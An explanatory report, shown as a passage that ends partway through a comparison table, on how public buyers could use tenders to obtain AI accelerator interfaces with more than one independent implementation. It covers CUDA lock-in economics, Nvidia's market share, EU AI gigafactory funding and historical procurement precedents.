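# Using government procurement to require more than one implementation of key computing interfaces

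## Computing interfaces, their implementations and how governments buy

Public procurement is the buying of goods, works and services by ministries, armed forces, universities, hospitals and other public bodies. Most large purchases go through a tender, in which the buyer publishes what it wants and how it will choose, suppliers submit bids, and the buyer signs a contract with the winner. The published terms can cover only price and delivery, or the buyer can also use them to pursue a wider aim, such as avoiding dependence on a single supplier. In computing, avoiding that dependence depends on whether programs written for one company's product will run on another's.

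An interface is the agreed set of commands, formats or signals through which one piece of hardware or software uses another. An implementation is a working product that does what the interface specifies. An interface has independent implementations if several companies have built such products separately and the same software runs on all of them. A dissatisfied buyer can then change supplier without rewriting its programs. If the programs run on only one company's product, the buyer must accept that company's price and delivery dates or pay to rewrite its programs for another product.

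CUDA, which belongs to the American chip designer Nvidia, is the best-known interface controlled by one company. Much of the world's AI software uses it to run on accelerators, which are chips (such as GPUs) built for the parallel arithmetic that AI and simulation need. CUDA runs in full only on Nvidia's chips. Governments now buy accelerators in quantity, which raises the question of whether they can use those orders to bring about open interfaces that more than one supplier implements.

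### Following one program down to the chip

A tax authority might offer a chatbot that answers questions about deductions. The authority downloads a language model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and runs the model on its own machines. When a taxpayer types a question, the web page sends it to the model through a serving interface, a fixed format for requests and replies over the network. Most serving software copies OpenAI's format, so the authority can often switch serving programs by changing little more than an address and a model name. However, OpenAI still controls the format, and the copies are incomplete.

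Kubernetes, an orchestration system that Google began and later gave to a foundation, picks machines with free accelerators, starts the serving program on them and restarts it when a machine fails. Dozens of companies sell certified Kubernetes products, but nearly all of these products package the same code and so share its flaws.

A model is a description of arithmetic, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, written in a framework. The usual framework is PyTorch, which Meta began and a foundation now runs. There is only one PyTorch, and each chip maker connects its hardware to it through a back end, an adapter that carries PyTorch's operations to the chip. Google and Meta built an open-source native back end for TPUs, Google's accelerators, which Simpson (2026) presented in *Introducing TorchTPU* only in October 2026. Amazon opened a public beta of its own adapter for its Trainium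 chips at about the same time, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). Some models moved to a TPU may need design changes or custom kernels, the small routines that do the heavy arithmetic, to get the most out of it.

Developers can also export a PyTorch model to ONNX, a file format that Microsoft and Facebook devised so that a model trained in one framework could run elsewhere. Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia each make software that reads ONNX files, but these programs differ in which of the format's operations they support.

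A compiler then turns the description into instructions for a particular chip. OpenXLA, which grew out of Google's in-house compiler, and Triton, OpenAI's language for writing kernels, can each compile one source program for several makes of chip. The accelerator programming interface sits below the compiler and provides the commands a program uses to reserve memory on the chip, copy data there and launch kernels. CUDA is at this level, along with its compilers and large libraries of ready-made routines. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, responded with HIP, which is part of its ROCm software collection. HIP's commands match CUDA's almost name for name. Khronos, an industry consortium, publishes two vendor-neutral alternatives, OpenCL and SYCL. Below this level, accelerator makers share almost nothing. Each has its own instruction set, so a program compiled for one make will not run on another.

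When a model is too large for one chip, the chips running it must constantly exchange partial results. Nvidia's chips do this over NVLink within a rack and often over InfiniBand between racks. Two industry consortia published alternatives in 2025, UALink for the short links and Ultra Ethernet for the long ones. Nvidia increasingly sells the lower layers as one unit. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia listed as shipped in its November 2026 results, is a rack of 72 GPUs with NVLink built in, so a buyer cannot replace NVLink and keep the chips.

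| Layer | Interface | Who controls it | Independent implementations, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | OpenAI-style web requests | OpenAI | Several, among them vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp |
| Orchestration | Kubernetes | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | One main body of code in dozens of certified packages |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch Foundation | One, with back ends for several makes of chip |
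| Model format | ONNX | LF AI & Data Foundation | At least three (Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia) |
| Compiler | OpenXLA | Open project, Google the main contributor | One, with plug-ins for several makes |
| Compiler | Triton | Open project that OpenAI began | One, with back ends for Nvidia, AMD and Intel |
| Accelerator programming | CUDA | Nvidia | One complete; partial ones from outsiders (SCALE, ZLUDA) |
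| Accelerator programming | HIP/ROCm | AMD | One complete; on Nvidia's chips HIP passes through CUDA |
| Accelerator programming | SYCL | Khronos | Two main ones (Intel's DPC++ and AdaptiveCpp) |
| Accelerator programming | OpenCL | Khronos | Several, but AI frameworks make little use of them |
| Chip | Instruction sets | Each maker | One per maker |
| Links within a rack | NVLink | Nvidia | One |
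| Links within a rack | UALink | UALink Consortium | Few, and new |
| Network between racks | InfiniBand | InfiniBand Trade Association | In practice one, Nvidia |
| Network between racks | Ultra Ethernet | Ultra Ethernet Consortium | Several, including AMD and Broadcom |

This stack offers the most choice near the top and the least around the chip. An open layer can also depend on a closed one. On Nvidia's hardware, for example, both of the main SYCL compilers reach the chip through CUDA's driver. The tax authority might therefore write all of its chatbot in PyTorch, write no CUDA code, and still find that one library in the middle of the stack works only on Nvidia's chips.

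### What "open" does and does not give a buyer

Suppliers use "open" to mean at least two things, neither of which guarantees a second supplier. An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement and that no single supplier controls. Open source is software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse.

An interface can have a published specification or open-source code and still leave buyers with little choice of supplier. An industry association publishes the InfiniBand specification, but Nvidia, which bought the InfiniBand specialist Mellanox in 2020, makes nearly all the current equipment. TorchTPU is open source, so buyers may study and alter its code, but its purpose is to run PyTorch on chips that only Google designs. By contrast, Intel and AMD separately build chips that use x86, the instruction set of ordinary processors, and run the same programs. Buyers have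 therefore had real competition for decades, although a newcomer would need licences from both companies to make a modern x86 chip.

Rival products can have different interfaces. AMD and Nvidia both sell GPUs, but a CUDA program written for Nvidia's can't simply be moved to AMD's, so a customer may be tied to one chip maker even in a market with five. A buyer who wants a competing bid this year needs independent implementations of the same interface. An open standard protects that choice in later years, because no owner can change the interface to shut out other suppliers. Open-source code helps a second company build its product faster and lets the buyer maintain the software if its maker stops supporting it.

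Control can also change hands. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that the company would buy Hugging Face, the site on which developers share more than 3 million AI models, for about $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would go on supporting other makers' accelerators and would not require Nvidia's. That is a promise from an owner, and a public body that relies on it would do well to have the same words in a contract. (Huang resigned in November, and NVIDIA announced his reinstatement on the 23rd of that month.)

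### How dominant Nvidia is

Estimates of Nvidia's market share in the second half of 2026 run from about 60% to about 90%. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cited industry estimates of around 80% of the market for high-end data-centre chips. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (Nvidia's "moat" under siege, 2026) put its share of the accelerator market at about 90%. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) estimated that Nvidia supplies about 60% of AI computing power.

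Much of the gap probably comes from chips that Google and Amazon design and have mostly kept in their own data centres. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in "H100 equivalents", which convert each chip's peak speed into a number of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Nvidia's share of that total is 65.5%, or 89% if Google and Amazon are excluded. A government that wanted chips in its own building, rather than computing time in a cloud, was buying in something close to that narrower market.

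The market has since widened somewhat. Google's TPUs now run in Meta's data centres, the first sale to outside customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Josh You calculates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google with the chips, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. But Nvidia is growing fast too. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice the figure a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that revenue, and the company's gross margin was 74.8%.

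Researchers' use of chips has changed less than orders have. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted mentions of chips in open research papers. Mentions of AMD rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, mentions of TPUs fell by 7%, and Nvidia stayed far ahead. This matters to a public buyer because universities train its future staff and write much of the software it will want to run.

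The biggest private customers have shown that it is possible to run several makes of chip. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists commitments from OpenAI and Meta to take six gigawatts of AMD chips each. It also reports that Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips and has arranged for up to a million TPUs. These companies run a few very large programs and can pay a team to adapt them to each chip, whereas most ministries and universities have many programs, each with a small staff.

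### Lock-in in numbers

Lock-in is a buyer's dependence on one supplier because switching would cost more than it saves. According to Koh, a firm that builds on CUDA ties its whole codebase to Nvidia, and switching is a nuisance even when a rival's hardware is cheaper or faster.

Suppose a research centre needs 1,000 new accelerators. Nvidia's top models cost about $30,000 each, according to Huxiu, so the order comes to about $30 million. A rival offers chips that do the same work for $24,000 each. (The rival's price and the switching costs that follow are invented for the example.) To switch, the centre would spend $4 million on engineers to adapt and retest its programs, spend $2 million running the old and new machines side by side, and lose research time worth another $2 million. The centre stays with Nvidia because switching would cost $8 million and save only $6 million on chips.

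Nvidia could even charge more. The highest price at which the centre still has no reason to leave is

*highest price = rival's price + switching cost ÷ number of chips*

which here is $24,000 + $8,000,000 ÷ 1,000, or $32,000. Now let the centre's programs use an interface that both makers implement, so that moving costs only $2 million. The ceiling falls to $26,000. Nvidia has to take $4,000 off each chip to keep the order, and on a gross margin of about 75% it can afford to. The centre is $4 million better off without having changed supplier at all, provided that the threat to leave is believable.

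The formula also shows that buyers with a lot of software and small chip orders suffer most, because switching costs grow with the amount of software while the saving grows with the number of chips. A small institute with twenty years of code is therefore in a far weaker position than a cloud company. An organisation with the same $8 million of switching costs has a ceiling of $26,000 if it orders 4,000 chips and $104,000 if it orders 100. In practice, no discount would persuade the buyer of 100 chips to leave.

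The example leaves out time. The centre pays to move once but gets the lower price at every later purchase, so an authority that judges each tender separately will undervalue the move. However, somebody must first pay to make the code portable, usually out of this year's budget for the benefit of a later one.

### Why a public buyer might want several implementations, and why it might not

The most obvious reason to want a second supplier is a lower price. Another is continuity of supply, which governments outside the United States have had reason to worry about. Singapore's national research supercomputer runs on more than 1,500 Nvidia H200 GPUs, and Koh reports that experts expect data-centre operators in South-east Asia to face stricter checks when they buy advanced American chips. A second supplier protects against disruption only to the extent that it isn't exposed to the same risks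 as the first. AMD is also American and falls under the same export rules as Nvidia, and AMD, Google and Nvidia all depend on TSMC of Taiwan to make their most advanced chips.

The security argument also depends on the products being built separately. Such products are unlikely to contain the same programming error, so an attack that breaks one will probably not break the other. Two Kubernetes packages that share code don't offer this protection against errors in that code. A buyer who does run two different systems has two sets of flaws to patch.

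A widely used interface, with a test that shows whether a chip implements it, could also let new suppliers compete on the chip itself. Today they also have to persuade customers to adapt their software to it. Huxiu cites a count by the market research firm Jon Peddie Research of about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs.

The drawbacks are cost, delay and lower performance. Someone has to maintain and test the software on two makes of hardware, and splitting an order can forfeit a volume discount. If the second implementation is still being designed, the buyer has to wait. Lower performance is the most serious drawback, because an interface shared by several makers tends to cover what all their chips can do and to lag behind the newest chip's capabilities. If portable code ran at only 80% of the speed of code written for CUDA, 1,000 chips would do the work of 800, and at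 $30,000 each the centre would have wasted $6 million, the same amount as the discount the rival was offering. The trade-off looks best for a body that will buy again and keeps its software longer than its machines. It may well be a bad one for a single purchase of the fastest computer available.

### Where a demand can go in a tender

A buyer who wants more than one implementation can put that demand in any of four places, and the choice determines what happens to a supplier who cannot meet it.

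The technical specification states what every product offered must do. The research centre could require the machine to compile and correctly run a given set of SYCL programs, and it would then reject any bid that failed, whatever its price. A requirement has more force here than anywhere else, but if only one product passes, the centre has created the monopoly it wanted to escape, and if none passes, it cannot buy a computer.

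A selection criterion concerns the bidding company's finances, staff and past work. For example, the centre could admit only firms that have already moved a large program between two makes of accelerator. Such a firm could still offer a machine that runs only CUDA.

With an award criterion, the centre might give up to 10 points out of 100 to bids whose software also runs on a second make of chip. A bid tied to one supplier can still win if it is cheap or fast enough, so the buyer learns what portability costs without risking the whole purchase. The weight matters because a criterion worth only two points may not change anyone's bid.

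A contract condition binds the winning bidder after signature. It might require the supplier to publish documentation for its interfaces, keep the centre's test programs working after each software update, and help move programs and data elsewhere when the contract ends. Because the supplier performs these duties later, a condition can cover things that do not exist at the time of the bid, such as a back end due in eighteen months. It is also the easiest of the four to neglect, because by the time the back end is late, the machine is installed, researchers depend on it, and the centre's only leverage is whatever payment or penalty it wrote into the contract.

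## How much of the market a public buyer controls

A supplier will meet a demand in a tender only if refusing would cost it more than complying. To comply with a demand for an open interface, a chip maker has to pay engineers to write, test and document the software. If it has locked-in customers, it also loses revenue, because private customers can use the new software too. Once their programs run on other makes of chip, the supplier has to charge them less or lose some of them.

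### A condition for compliance

A supplier will comply if

*margin × public sales at stake > cost of compliance + profit lost on private sales*

with every amount taken over the same period, such as a year or the life of a contract. The left side is the profit the supplier gives up by refusing. "Public sales at stake" covers less than everything governments buy from it. It leaves out purchases that an exemption would allow anyway, purchases for which no rival's product would do, and chips that the supplier could simply sell to somebody else.

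An invented supplier of roughly Nvidia's size sells $400 billion of accelerators a year at a margin of 75%. A group of governments buys $4 billion of them and adopts a common requirement. If the supplier refused to comply, it would lose $3 billion in profit. If the engineering needed to comply costs $500 million, complying is worthwhile only if the supplier loses less than $2.5 billion on its $396 billion of private sales, or about 0.6%. If complying forced it to cut prices for private customers by 1%, it would lose nearly $4 billion, so it would refuse.

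How large a share of sales would the governments need? Ignoring the engineering, which is small at this scale, the two sides balance when

*public share = price cut ÷ (margin + price cut)*

where the price cut is the discount that private customers could extract once they were free to leave. A cut of 5% gives a public share of about 6%. The research centre in the earlier example got its chips for $26,000 instead of $30,000, a cut of 13%. If every private customer could do as well, the governments would need about 15% of the supplier's sales, or $60 billion a year. They would need about 18% if they took the same discount themselves, because their own orders would then be worth less to the supplier.

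The calculation is very different for a challenger. Suppose it sells $10 billion of chips a year at a 50% margin, sells none to these governments, and would also have to spend $500 million on engineering. If it wins a quarter of the governments' $4 billion, it recovers the engineering cost in the first year. It has few locked-in customers to lose, and it benefits when other suppliers' customers are less locked in. If 1% of the dominant supplier's private sales moved to the challenger, it would gain almost $2 billion in profit, far more than it would earn from the public contracts.

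A requirement that the dominant supplier rejects can therefore still have an effect, by moving $4 billion of sales to its rivals. The governments get chips that may be slower or less familiar, and the rivals get money and users to help them improve their software. This is probably the more realistic way for a modest buyer to influence the market. It works only if the rivals' products are already good enough to buy, and the effect may not last, because a rival that grows large on its own interface will have the same reasons to keep it closed.

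A public buyer has even less leverage when chips are scarce, because a supplier that can't meet demand loses almost nothing by turning one customer away. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 while assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A company that expects to grow without those sales is unlikely to change its main product for one ministry, especially since other governments would then ask for the same.

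European buyers have nonetheless obtained expensive concessions from the large American cloud companies. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University report (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), surveyed products sold as giving countries more control over their AI. It found that the cloud companies had expanded their "sovereign" services to keep access to markets, although these services cost more and are harder to run. Amazon built a European cloud that is physically separate from the rest of its network and operated only by EU residents. In France, a company majority-owned by the defence group Thales runs a cloud built on Google's technology.

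The condition helps to explain why the companies agreed. Compliance was expensive, but they lost almost no profit on private sales, because customers of the new clouds still depend on Amazon's or Google's technology. A demand for interchangeable products threatens that profit. Suppliers may well resist such a demand even if it is cheap to meet, while accepting a more expensive one that leaves customers locked in.

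### When the military bought nearly every chip

An integrated circuit puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. When American companies began selling them in the early 1960s, almost the only customers were military and space programmes, above all the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo guidance computer. The last column below is derived from the yearly figures for American production in the economist John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971).

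| Year | Production ($ million) | Average price | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | $50.00 | 100% | 4 |
| 1963 | 16 | $31.60 | 94% | 15 |
| 1964 | 41 | $18.50 | 85% | 35 |
| 1965 | 79 | $8.33 | 72% | 57 |
| 1966 | 148 | $5.05 | 53% | 78 |
| 1967 | 228 | $3.32 | 43% | 98 |
| 1968 | 312 | $2.33 | 37% | 115 |

In 1962 a chip maker had no private sales to protect, so it had strong reason to accept the military's terms, including a requirement that a second company be able to make the same part. By 1968 the government was spending almost thirty times as much, but its share of the market had fallen by nearly two-thirds, to 37%. A supplier weighs a government's orders against everything else it sells, so a government can spend more and still lose influence if its share falls. Even so, 37% is well above the 15% in the worked example.

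The government's purchases helped to reduce its share of the market. Early orders paid for factories and experience, prices fell by 95% in six years, and makers of commercial computers began to buy. The military therefore had the most influence over the technology when it was new and the market was tiny. With AI accelerators, private buyers came first. Nvidia sold GPUs to video-game players, then to researchers and cloud companies, and most governments became large buyers only after CUDA was already the usual way to program GPUs. A government that wants a position like the military's in 1962 has to look for parts of computing where private demand is still small.

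### Public and private spending in 2026

The largest current test in Europe is the plan for "AI gigafactories", data centres big enough to train very large models. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, opened the tender in July 2026. The EU and national governments are offering a total of €10 billion ($11.4 billion in Associated Press, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026).

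Only a fifth of that is firm. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) commits €1 billion of EU money, which participating states must at least match. A further €4 billion from the EU, with the same matching, depends on a budget for 2028 to 2034 that the EU has yet to adopt. The public buyers will pay the firm €2 billion (about $2.3 billion) over five years, or roughly $460 million a year.

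Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the October quarter, or about $1.2 billion a day. The firm public money for the gigafactories equals about two days of those sales, and the full €10 billion would equal less than ten. Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) puts data-centre revenue in the previous quarter at $89 billion. The increase of $18.6 billion between the two quarters is considerably more than all the public money on offer.

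Private buyers dominate this market. Nvidia earned $60.1 billion of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter from "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, according to secwatch.observer. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast combined capital spending of roughly $500 billion for the year, much of it for AI data centres. The annual public money firmly committed to the gigafactories is less than a thousandth of that $500 billion.

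Governments also buy AI computing for national laboratories, armed forces, universities and ordinary administration, and no single total covers all of it. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for systems that a country runs on its own soil, and its sales of these systems give a generous upper figure. Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that these sales bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue, and that they could reach $200 billion in the coming years.

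The 14% share, which is close to the 15% in the worked example, may no longer hold. Sovereign sales of $30 billion at a 14% share imply total revenue of about $214 billion a year, but at the October quarter's pace Nvidia's annual revenue is now more than $460 billion. If sovereign sales had stayed at $30 billion, their share would have fallen to between 6% and 7%. They have probably grown too, but Nvidia's published split between hyperscale and other data-centre customers does not show them separately.

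Much of this money also isn't public procurement. Nvidia's usual partner in a country is a telecoms company, such as Ooredoo in Qatar or Telconet in Ecuador, which buys the machines and rents them out. A telecoms company wants equipment its customers already know how to use, regardless of its government's view of lock-in. No single body decides for all the buyers, either. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries in which Nvidia had led or supported such projects. Even if those countries made up the whole 14% in equal shares, each would account for just over half a percent of Nvidia's sales.

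Nvidia sells these buyers an "AI factory", a ready-made package of chips, networking, software and data-centre design. The package spares a country the work of choosing and fitting together the parts, and gives it control over where its data is and who runs the machines. Governments have been spending a good deal on this form of sovereignty, but Meinhardt and colleagues warn that a country relying on Nvidia for every layer may end up more tightly locked in to its supplier.

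### The gigafactories: buying computing time instead of chips

The EU is dividing its gigafactory money among up to four medium-sized projects and up to three large ones. It measures their size in H100 equivalents.

| | Medium project | Large project |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at first | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money at first, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
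| Further EU money, not yet budgeted | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Contribution from states | At least equal to the EU's | At least equal to the EU's |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

For each project, the EU pays the lower of the fixed sum and 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment. States at least match that, so public money normally covers up to 34%. A consortium of companies finances the rest of the equipment, the building and the running costs. EuroHPC JU estimates the investment at €4 billion to €5 billion or more per gigafactory.

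Suppose a large project begins with €1 billion of computing equipment. The EU and the states each contribute €170 million, and the consortium pays the remaining €660 million. If the equipment costs €2 billion, 17% would be €340 million, but the EU caps its contribution at €200 million. With the states matching that amount, the public share falls from 34% to 20%, so public funders have less influence over the more expensive facility's decisions.

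This money pays for computing time rather than directly for chips. As Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains, EU law allowed the public side to support the gigafactories either by contributing to the cost of the computing equipment or by promising to buy computing time of equivalent value. EuroHPC JU chose the promise. The public buyers begin to pay, in instalments over five years, only after the consortium has borrowed or raised the money, bought the hardware and started the machines.

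The chip maker's customer is therefore the consortium (or a company that builds servers for it), which must do its own leverage calculation. It has to sell the rest of its computing capacity to private customers, many of whom have programs written for CUDA. The tender allows these customers to include large cloud companies. If a second make of chip deterred private customers, the consortium could lose more than the public contract brings in. Stan (2026) observed in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips would still be American.

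Under this arrangement, a condition in the public contract can apply to the entire facility, although public money covers only part of it. In the example with €1 billion of equipment, €340 million of public purchases could shape all the orders. EuroHPC JU already uses such conditions for other purposes, such as ensuring that EU companies control the facility and that its users are screened.

Buying computing time also reduces the public buyers' lock-in, because they will be purchasing more than bare access to chips. In the medium projects, half of the initial purchase is for managed platforms on which developers build models with tools such as PyTorch, and half is for ready-to-use AI services. A tax authority that sends questions to a hosted model doesn't need to know which chip produces the answer. When its five years are over, it could move to another provider far more easily than a laboratory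 with its own machines and CUDA code. That helps the authority but puts little pressure on Nvidia.

Whether the public side could have asked for more depends partly on how many companies want the contracts. According to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), the European Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after no bids had arrived. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids in the last few days. The later extension for medium projects was meant to give member states time to finish their budgets and commit their share (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

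At least one group was preparing an offer in November. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a consortium of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton, with sites planned in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. But a buyer that hasn't settled its budget and can't be sure of getting several bids is in a weak position to insist on a second make of chip.

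### Whether private buyers follow

The leverage condition holds private customers' requirements fixed. But if a public rule leads some of them to make the same demand, the supplier risks losing their orders as well as the government's. The best evidence that this can happen comes from buildings.

Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied LEED, a standard under which an American non-profit organisation certifies buildings as environmentally sound. Some Californian cities required their own new public buildings to meet the standard, but did not require this of private developers. The study followed several hundred cities from 2001 to 2008 and compared those that adopted a rule with similar ones that did not. After a city adopted a rule, private developers there registered more projects for LEED certification, and more local building professionals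 qualified in the standard.

Simcoe and Toffel also looked at neighbouring cities without such a rule, because a green-minded city might both pass one and attract green developers even if the rule had no effect. Private use of LEED rose in the neighbouring cities too, which fits the idea that architects and builders trained for public contracts then offered the same skills to other clients nearby. Public demand gave these professionals a reason to learn LEED at a time when few private developers asked for it, partly because so few professionals knew it.

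Accelerators have a similar problem. Programmers don't learn SYCL because few employers want it, and employers don't ask for it because few programmers know it. If universities and government laboratories required portable code, some of their staff would take the skill to private companies. But the effect would probably be smaller than it was with LEED, for two reasons. No dominant builder risked losing its customers as LEED spread, whereas Nvidia has a great deal to lose from portable software and can spend heavily to keep CUDA more attractive. And a city is a large buyer in its local building market, while even the EU is a small one in the world market for AI chips.

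A French policy is closer to computing. In September 2012 the prime minister's office issued a circular telling government agencies to favour open-source options when buying software. Frank Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, compared France with other EU countries before and after the circular. Programmers in France then made nearly 600,000 more open-source contributions a year on the code-hosting site GitHub than the comparison predicted. Nagle estimated that paying developers to write the same code would have cost about $20 million a year.

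Nagle also found that the number of French companies using open-source software grew by an additional 0.6% to 5.4% a year, and the number of new IT companies by an additional 9% to 18%. The result for contributions is more convincing, since agencies that use open-source software have a direct reason to pay people to fix it, whereas many other things affect how many companies people start. In late 2013, for example, the French government launched La French Tech, a large campaign to support start-ups, and a comparison between countries can't easily separate its effects from the circular's.

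For accelerators, a purchasing rule might bring more programmers to work on the software around the chip, such as PyTorch back ends, the SYCL compilers or AMD's ROCm, and every buyer could use the results. However, open code can still depend on CUDA, so a rule modelled on the French one might add thousands of contributions to programs that run only on Nvidia's chips. To avoid this, a government would have to ask for code that runs on more than one make of chip. Additional work worth $20 million a year could noticeably improve a small compiler project, but it would be less than Nvidia spends on software.

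### Ways to increase leverage

Ten governments that each account for 1.5% of a supplier's sales could reach the 15% threshold by buying jointly. But the supplier can try to split the group by offering one member a discount or early delivery to drop the demand, and each member gains by accepting while the others hold out. A binding agreement made before the tender, with the money already committed, makes such deals harder.

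The EU's gigafactories are partly set up for joint purchasing. Eighteen member states had signed a joint procurement agreement by the summer of 2026, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), and EuroHPC JU signs the contracts on their behalf. But the pooled money goes to as many as seven consortia, and each chooses its own hardware. If all seven contracts contained the same interface requirement, it would cover at least 600,000 H100 equivalents once the projects reached full size, or about a fifth of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Spread over several years, that would be a modest order for Nvidia but a very large one for AMD, which shipped 226,000 in that quarter.

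A government can also let a bigger buyer bargain for it. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that a country may do better to rent from a large cloud company, which has more power to negotiate with Nvidia, than to order an AI factory itself. This might well lower the price, but it is less likely to lead to open interfaces, because the cloud companies also benefit from locking in their customers, and Amazon and Google have their own chips to promote.

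Governments are nearly the only customers for some kinds of computing, such as nuclear-weapons simulation, global weather forecasting and secret networks cut off from the internet. In these markets they have almost the same position that the military had in 1962. Suppliers have few private sales to protect in these markets, and they can make a special product for the state without changing what they sell to everyone else.

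If a supplier can open an interface for defence customers only, private buyers don't benefit and the main market stays the same. The supplier can also lose interest in a niche that uses a version of its ordinary product. Much scientific simulation needs double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, while AI needs far fewer. Public laboratories are among the main users of double precision, but Nvidia greatly reduced double-precision speed in its Blackwell Ultra chips to make room for AI arithmetic. The laboratories had a large share of a small market, and the AI market was worth more to Nvidia.

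**Advance purchase commitments.** A buyer can promise to purchase a product that does not exist yet, provided it meets a stated standard. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to raise the price manufacturers would receive for early doses of pneumococcal vaccine supplied to poor countries. In return, the manufacturers accepted a ceiling on later prices. The donors paid only for vaccine that met the standard and that countries asked for.

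A purchase guarantee suits challengers, whose main risk is developing a product that nobody buys. Suppose a challenger must spend $500 million on engineering and earns a 50% margin on sales before that expense. If it has only an even chance of winning $1 billion in orders, it can expect to earn $250 million, so the project isn't worth starting. If a government guarantees the $1 billion in orders for a product that passes the test, the challenger earns $500 million and breaks even before making any private sales.

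In November 2025 the British government announced a commitment of this kind for AI chips, worth up to £100 million. It offered to be the first customer for British companies' inference chips, which run trained models, if the chips met set performance standards. At a 50% margin, £100 million of orders would leave £50 million for development. That could pay for a good compiler team for several years, but it is probably far less than the cost of designing a leading accelerator and all its software. It could still help a start-up raise the rest from investors.

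The effect of a promise to buy chips depends on the standard they must meet. If the standard covers only speed, a maker can meet it with a closed interface, and the government will have paid for one more product that runs only its own programs. Requiring the chip to also run a published set of programs through an interface that other makers support would give the government a possible second supplier for the same money.

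The gigafactory contracts work partly as an advance commitment, since the public buyers promise to purchase computing time before the machines exist. The larger sum, up to €8 billion, comes in later stages, which EuroHPC JU makes conditional on a consortium meeting its obligations under the contract. The public side can therefore use that money to reward consortia that meet them. But a chip maker deciding whether to support another interface cannot count on any of it until the EU adopts its next budget.

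## Choosing which interface to require

A buyer with leverage can waste it by requiring the wrong interface. In August 1990 the US government, then the largest single purchaser of networking equipment, began requiring its agencies to buy products that followed a set of international standards called OSI. The agencies kept buying and using TCP/IP, the protocols the internet runs on, and the government dropped the requirement in May 1995. Some of the trouble was visible before the rule took effect, and a buyer today can check for the same signs.

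### Six tests for a candidate

The buyer should first check which products are already on sale. At least two suppliers, working independently, should each be able to deliver a product now and name a customer who uses it. A published specification or a promise of support next year doesn't count. Two packages of the same code don't count either, although one compiler with separate back ends for AMD and Nvidia chips does at least give the buyer a choice of chip.

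More than one company should control the interface. A single owner can alter it to suit its own products or change the terms on which others use it. In 2023, for example, HashiCorp moved Terraform, a widely used program for setting up cloud systems, to a licence that stopped rivals from building competing products on it. The buyer should find out who votes on changes and whether any member has a veto.

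Patents need a separate check, because permission to copy code doesn't always include permission to use the inventions in it. The Apache 2.0 licence, common in open-source projects, includes an express patent licence from everyone who contributed code. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents. Some standards bodies make their members license patents free of charge, while others let them charge a "reasonable" fee, which an open-source project with no sales can't pay.

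The interface should already have a conformance test, as the programming language COBOL did when the US government bought compilers for it. Otherwise the buyer and a losing bidder can argue indefinitely about whether a product complies.

Performance has to be adequate on the buyer's own programs, and the price difference determines what is adequate. The research centre in the earlier example could save a fifth by buying a rival's chip. If portable code ran on that chip at less than 80% of its present speed, the cheaper chip would be the worse buy, even before counting the cost of moving.

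The last test is whether a newcomer may implement the interface without the owner's permission. Khronos and similar bodies publish their specifications so that others can implement them. For CUDA, the answer depends on copyright and contract law.

The table applies the six tests to seven interfaces as they stood in late 2026.

| Interface | Independent products on sale | Control | Patent terms | Conformance test | Performance | Freedom to reimplement |
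|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYCL | Two main compilers; among the big GPU makers, only Intel ships its own | Khronos | Royalty-free from members, for conformant products | Yes | Often close to CUDA in scientific code; few AI libraries | Yes |
| OpenCL | Yes, from AMD, Intel, Nvidia and others | Khronos | As for SYCL | Yes, long established | Good for simple kernels, poor for AI | Yes |
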